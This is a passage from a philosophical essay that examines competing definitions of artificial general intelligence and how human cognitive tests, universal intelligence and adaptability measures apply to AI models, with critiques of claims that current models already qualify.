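The objection to giving models human tests is that the evidence for the tests' validity comes from people and does not automatically apply to models. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues accept part of this objection. They urge care in drawing conclusions from tasks designed for people, and see value in developing tests specifically for AI, much as researchers developed tests of cognition for animals. A test made for human eyes, for example, would miss much of what a hawk's specialised vision can do.

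Burnell and colleagues defend human psychology as a "starting point" for AI evaluation. They expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit their ten faculties, and plan to revise the list. Starting from human psychology is reasonable for deciding what to test, because a century of research on people has produced many more ideas than anyone would invent from scratch. It provides less support for interpreting the scores, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge by calling for empirical work on how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks.

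Regulators also rely on these interpretations. Kearns points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators may assess with benchmarks. They could impose duties on a harmless model because contamination inflated its scores, or overlook a dangerous one that scored poorly because of format errors.

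The evidence needed to interpret a model's score on a human test depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a model can repeat nine digits, the test result is enough. If the claim is that the model has a good working memory, the score should also predict how well it does at other tasks that need one, such as keeping track of the disks in the Tower of Hanoi without writing down their positions. Researchers could check this by giving the digit tests and the disk task to a few dozen models of similar size and training. If repeating digits backwards predicted success with the disks and repeating them forwards did not, they should keep only the backward test for models, even if both tests work well for people.

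## Human cognition as the standard of intelligence

Even when a test measures the same ability in people and in models, someone still has to explain why a machine would need that ability to be generally intelligent. Many of the frameworks rely on an argument that their authors rarely spell out:

1. People are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts.
2. Human intelligence divides into known abilities.
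3. These abilities are what makes it general.
4. Therefore a machine is generally intelligent if and only if it matches them.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI comes close to treating human cognition as the standard of intelligence. Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed an earlier, blunter version in 2003, in which an agent is intelligent if and only if it excels at all validated tests of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter quote this proposal in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and object that a machine could get a respectable IQ score with separate programs for number series, shape puzzles and verbal analogies, yet be nearly useless at anything else.

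### What the premises support

The first premise concerns which examples of intelligence we have, and a single example can't show which of its features are essential. Someone who had only seen sundials might think every clock needs a shadow. The second premise shares the weaknesses of factor analysis, which misses abilities that all adults share. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog post, goes further and describes human-level intelligence as several related things, so a machine can have it in one sense but not in another.

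The third premise is doubtful because people have many abilities that may contribute little to their generality, such as recognising faces at a glance. Much of what people can do also depends on writing, tools and each other. For example, no one could build an airliner alone, however good their memory and reasoning.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises support the claim that matching human abilities is sufficient for general intelligence, but "if and only if" means those abilities are also necessary. That requires a further premise, that nothing else could produce the same generality, which observing one species can't establish.

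In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation. Legg and Hutter report the argument that passing isn't sufficient for intelligence, because a huge table of stored answers could pass. They say a more common objection is that passing isn't necessary, because the machine has to imitate typing errors and slow arithmetic. In one contest, a judge took a person for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that judges in a 2025 experiment took GPT-4.5 for human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they judged actual people to be human. The test must partly measure what judges expect people to be like if a machine can seem more human than people do.

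### A hard case

A hypothetical system runs a large port. It receives readings from thousands of sensors as numbers, and messages as text, but can't see or hear. It stores no memories of its own, but reads a complete log of past events before each decision. Given a manual and some data, it can learn within a day to run a power grid, forecast floods or design alloys.

Like any text-only system, the port controller could score at most 74 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. The maximum would fall to 64 per cent if the testers treated the log as an external tool and gave the controller no points for memory storage. Someone who thinks human abilities are necessary can respond to this case in three ways.

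People fail every task that involves following thousands of sensors at once, but we don't usually take this as evidence that they lack general intelligence. Anyone who says the controller isn't general because it fails every task that involves a picture therefore has to argue that pictures matter more.

The second is to say that such a system is impossible, because nothing could learn so many jobs without human-like memory and perception. This is a causal claim that evidence could support or refute.

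The third response is to count reading the log as a kind of memory and reading the sensors as a kind of perception. Burnell and colleagues could say this, because they judge memory by how well a system retains information. This response makes the necessity claim much more plausible, but it removes most of what made the claim about human cognition. "Memory" now means whatever lets a system use the past, so the types of human memory are no longer a guide to what a machine needs.

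### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to people. They describe it informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward each time it is right. If the coins are fair, it does best by always guessing one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

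The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

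Legg and Hutter need to weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them. They favour simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$, fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

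Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would do, but they suggest that people might score no higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. If so, humans, the example on which the first premise relies, would be only moderately intelligent by this measure.

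Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may run forever with no way to tell whether they will ever produce the right output. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no pattern at all, even though a test can check for only a limited number of patterns. Similarly, a tester could estimate an agent's score from a sample of randomly generated environments.

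A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose describing chess takes 1,000 bits in one language, while another has a special two-bit command for it. Switching to the second language raises the weight of chess from $2^{-1000}$ to one quarter, which makes Deep Blue one of the most intelligent agents by this measure. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they acknowledge that it can change the ranking of agents and that nobody has found an elegant solution.

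*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. One hundred bits is about the length of a dozen typed characters. An environment as complicated as a hospital ward would therefore contribute practically nothing to the score, even though that is where a nurse's intelligence is useful.

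### Adaptation with too few resources

AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible universal intelligence. Before each action it considers every environment it might be in and every future that might follow, so no real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter quote Wang's 1995 definition of intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". By that definition, AIXI would seem not to be intelligent, because it never runs short of time or memory.

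Legg and Hutter object that the condition of limited resources is either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, there is no need to say so. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they had plenty of resources. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

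The rat example is a good argument against ranking systems by efficiency, but Wang's definition, as quoted, doesn't rank them. It specifies the circumstances in which a system has to adapt. This excludes a table of stored answers, which could pass the Turing test but never adapts. The definition is also closer to the situation of a doctor who has to treat a patient before all the test results are back.

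Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds on Wang's definition. He objects that Legg and Hutter, like Chollet, treat intelligence as a property of software alone. If $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ the hardware that turns it into behaviour and $f_3$ the environment that determines whether the behaviour succeeds, the result is

$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

The same software can succeed or fail depending on its hardware and environment. For example, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed greatly when the same network ran with a different harness. The environment also includes the person who wanted the system built and who decides whether it has done its job.

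Bennett compares whole systems by how adaptable they are. System A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and others too. He calls a system AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" would plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance exploring with acting on what it already knows. He thinks this requires autonomy and motives.

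Comparing tasks often doesn't show which of two systems is more adaptable. The port controller can follow thousands of sensors, which a human scientist can't do, but it can't look down a microscope, so neither is more adaptable than the other. If "at least as generally" means completing every task that a human scientist can, the controller fails, and human abilities become necessary again. If it means something looser, Bennett needs a way to weigh one task against another.

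Bennett also predicted that models that rely on scale, such as GPT-4, will always struggle with novelty, because by definition there are few examples of anything new. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some evidence that this prediction does not extend to later systems. He could reply that reasoning models are different, since he already classed OpenAI's o3 as a hybrid of approximation and more structured methods.

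### Is human intelligence general?

LeCun rejects the first premise. The Decoder reported that he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast in late 2025. According to Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*, he later explained that he objected to using "general" to mean "human level", because he considers people extremely specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

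Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say it is circular to define generality by what people can do and then present people as the model of generality. They think evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people overestimate their own range because they can't see which abilities they lack. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. They argue that he seems good at chess only compared with other people. Since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him easily, they conclude that humans in general are bad at chess.

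This example confuses breadth of ability with level of ability. Losing to a computer shows that people don't play chess as well as possible, but not that their abilities cover a narrow range. A person who plays mediocre chess, cooks, drives and does her own accounts has a broader range than Deep Blue. Echolocation, another of their examples, is better evidence because certain animals can do it and most people can't.

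According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis replies that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, meaning that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They correctly answer that real people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. For example, a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts has to cover $2^{100}$ cases, or about $10^{30}$. If the rule has no pattern, a learner has to store every answer separately, and no brain or computer has enough memory to do that.

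But nearly all these rules are patternless lists that nobody has any reason to learn. The calculation shows that no physical system is universal, which Hassabis didn't deny. His own standard has the opposite problem of counting too many things as general, since an ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory can also compute anything computable. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine, but usually much more slowly, and that a system that responds too slowly for its circumstances may be less intelligent for that reason.

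The dispute has little to do with how good current models are. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said they were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun also doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure this by how quickly the system learns. They consider their definition closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call such a system general and object to his use of people as the benchmark. They argue that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry, because a specialist will usually outperform a system that has to spread its resources across many tasks.

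The slogan fits poorly with the definition, which calls for a system that can learn both to fold laundry and to fold proteins. The paper allows for this by saying that a broad system might contain specialised parts. A single product could then still do both, and calling it "adaptable" instead of "general" would describe the same range of abilities.

They also dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats all others when every possible problem counts equally. But Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler problems more weight, which is why some agents can score higher than others. The formula is also a scale, so it can be useful even if no agent reaches the top.

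### Which tasks, and whose?

None of the four alternatives requires a machine to have a human mind, but each leaves a choice to people.

| Definition | Would the port controller qualify? | What people still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | It would get a score, but there is no pass mark | The programming language, and so which environments count as simple |
| Wang | Probably, if it can cope when there is no time to reread the whole log | What counts as successful adaptation |
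| Bennett | No, if it has to complete every task that a human scientist can | The purpose of the system, and which scientist to compare it with |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | No, because it can't learn to outdo people at tasks that require sight | Which tasks outside the human range are useful |

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) explains why adaptation is less neutral for machines than for animals, although it seems to be the most neutral of these ideas because animals adapted long before anyone measured it. A bird that migrates has adapted if migrating helps it survive, but an AI agent has no comparable interest in survival. Researchers therefore look at whether the agent can do its task in new conditions. For example, they might train a person and a program to recognise faces in Japan, then test both in Kenya and the Netherlands. The results can be precise, but they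 depend on which tasks researchers choose, and researchers choose face recognition because people find it useful.

Goldfeder and colleagues leave the same choice open. They say they haven't defined "utility" or how to decide which tasks are important, and that the answer hardly affects their argument. But it does affect their measure. A system may learn molecular design quickly and bedside manner slowly, so whether it counts as a fast learner depends on which of these matters.

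A measure of intelligence that people intend to use can reasonably reflect human interests. A transport ministry, for example, has good reason to care more about driving than about echolocation. But it is a mistake to present such a choice as a fact about intelligence itself. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this mistake "presuming value-neutrality" and gives universal intelligence as an example.

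### The case that models already qualify

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) accept people as the example of general intelligence but deny that a machine has to resemble them. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, they conclude that current language models have general intelligence. The lead author, Eddy Keming Chen, is a philosopher, and his colleagues work on machine learning, linguistics and data science.

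In passages that Daily Nous quotes, they begin with a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in those fields), but not perfection, mastery of every subject or a human-like design. They avoid LeCun's objection by setting aside the view that even people lack general intelligence, which they consider too remote from most discussion of AI.

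Their argument is an inference to the best explanation. When a colleague solves unfamiliar problems and talks sensibly about many subjects, we conclude that she is intelligent without looking inside her head. They think the same behaviour should count equally in a model's favour. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and they sort it into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
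- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say that models have reached the first two tiers. The third can't be a requirement, since hardly any human has reached it.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who claim that generality arrived with language models, set a lower standard than Chen and colleagues, who require depth as well as breadth. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted the models of 2023 as general, although those models fell well short of experts in many fields. The two groups agree about the models of 2026, but a system that was broad but bad at everything would meet only Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard.

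### Answers to the usual objections

Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that models have no body by arguing that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and they accuse critics of anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that their own definition is anthropocentric. If general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks people can do, an alien that can't control a body might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues could answer that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, but their conclusion would then depend on which tasks they count as cognitive.

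Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, says that no serious expert thinks general intelligence requires a human body. He finds it more plausible that it requires feedback from one's surroundings and the ability to respond to it. Hawking had both, and the port controller does too. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message also has both, within software. Conner's version improves on the original objection, but it no longer excludes all current systems.

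Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. Most of us would call such an oracle intelligent, which is a reason not to make autonomy part of the definition of intelligence. But the example doesn't address the causal claim that Conner has in mind, that a system can't cope with a wide range of new situations unless it can set itself new goals. That claim needs evidence from real systems that face such situations.

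On learning, they compare a chess player who took ten years to become a master with one who took a single year, and say that both are equally good players. The two do play equally well, but the faster learner would be more intelligent by Chollet's measure. The example supports their conclusion only if intelligence depends on what someone can do now, not on how quickly she could learn something else.

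One argument that hallucination is compatible with general intelligence is that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi replies that models make errors of a completely different kind from people's. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly which subjects she is unsure about, whereas a model's mistakes are unpredictable. Researchers can test this difference by comparing stated confidence with accuracy in both people and models. Without that comparison, the analogy shows that a generally intelligent system can make mistakes, but not that models' mistakes are as manageable as people's.

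Another objection is that models only recombine their training data and so must fail at anything new. Readers debated this in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). One wrote that models can only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen, but that most human work, including science, is interpolation too. Another replied that the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the examples doesn't hold for systems with so many dimensions, because almost any new input lies outside the range of the training examples. If that is right, "only interpolates" doesn't describe a measurable limit, and critics would do better to name tasks they expect models to fail.

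### The same behaviour as different evidence

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argues on Daily Nous that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because a large enough table of stored replies could handle any typed conversation without being intelligent. Such a table would be impossibly large, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ sequences of 100 words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant because his point is conceptual.

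Maudlin is right that the behaviour doesn't prove intelligence, but an inference to the best explanation doesn't require proof. Intelligence only has to explain the system's behaviour better than the alternatives do, and no language model is large enough to be a lookup table of responses to every possible conversation. Maudlin adds that language models are proof that an unintelligent system needn't be that large, but this assumes they are unintelligent, which is what he set out to show.

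His other argument is better. An inference of this kind should use all the available evidence, including where the behaviour came from. We rightly draw different conclusions from an exam result if we learn that the candidate had a phone. Bayes' theorem expresses this as

$$\frac{P(G \mid B)}{P(\text{not } G \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid G)}{P(B \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

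where $G$ means that the candidate has general intelligence and $B$ is the behaviour. Suppose that we start with even odds and that a generally intelligent candidate passes an exam 99 per cent of the time. These figures are invented.

| Candidate | Chance of passing without general intelligence | Probability of general intelligence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Without access to stored answers | 1% | 99% |
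| Trained on many similar exams | 50% | 66% |

So the same result can be much weaker evidence about a model than about a person, and treating it as such isn't bias. Chen and colleagues can reply that evidence accumulates. If the second candidate passed five such exams, the probability would rise to 97 per cent, provided that memorised material helped independently on each one. But if the same training data helped with all five, the later exams would add much less. Tasks that the training data couldn't have covered would therefore support their case best, but the human exams in their second tier are among those it is most likely to have covered.

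In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and language models altogether. He argues that Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes, when only the human mind is one. In his view, we have no alternative explanation for people's cognitive behaviour, but the statistical optimisation of token prediction is already a sufficient explanation for a language model's, without reference to understanding or intelligence. To establish AGI, he says, one would need evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

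This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, its mechanism would fully account for human behaviour, but people would still be intelligent. Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle, but a machine whose designers understood it perfectly could never meet his condition.

His explanation is also incomplete. "It was trained to predict tokens" explains how a network acquired its abilities, just as "it evolved by natural selection" explains how a brain did. Neither explains how the network or the brain adds two numbers or follows an argument. Vannacci grants that a model's complexity makes it hard to retrace how it produces a given output. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. If researchers found that a model solves equations by a procedure that works for any equation,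 that mechanism would be evidence of intelligence rather than an alternative to it.

Other readers doubted, for different reasons, that the comparison was fair. One, on Leiter Reports, wanted the machine to match a person while using the same energy and space, and compared current models to a projectile that its makers fire from a huge cannon and call flight. Legg and Hutter's rat example is a good reply if the question is how intelligent a system is, but the objection has more force if the question is whether the machine works anything like a mind, or whether anyone can afford to run it.

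Another reader asked what "it" refers to when someone says that a model is intelligent. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are separate products, but one network also holds millions of conversations at once, and the reader thinks only human convention divides this activity into individuals. Chen and colleagues don't need to settle that question, but all their evidence needs to come from one system, however they define it. The AGI Society made the same point about the claims for Astra.

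### AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer researchers to stop organising their work around AGI, whether or not a system already qualifies. They don't define AGI, because they think people disagree about it for legitimate reasons. People who value scientific discovery will want different things from AGI than people who value paid work or care for others.

Using one word for all these aims creates what they call an illusion of consensus. They also describe "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. For example, a school that buys a general assistant may put off deciding whether to use it to mark essays, and discover only later that nobody has checked whether it marks them fairly.

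Goldfeder and colleagues also want to drop AGI, but would replace it with another single goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals, several approaches to each, and a wider range of people and disciplines to choose them. If the field does need one unifying aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This aim is even vaguer than AGI, and people disagree at least as much about what benefits them, but its advantage is that it obviously involves a value judgement.

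Their argument is about what researchers should try to build, so it doesn't show that Chen and colleagues are wrong about what exists. It also doesn't make gap analysis useless. A developer who has given up on AGI may still want to know that a model can't remember last week's instructions, because that affects whether it can manage a patient's medication. The developer can judge that this job requires memory without deciding whether every intelligent being needs it.
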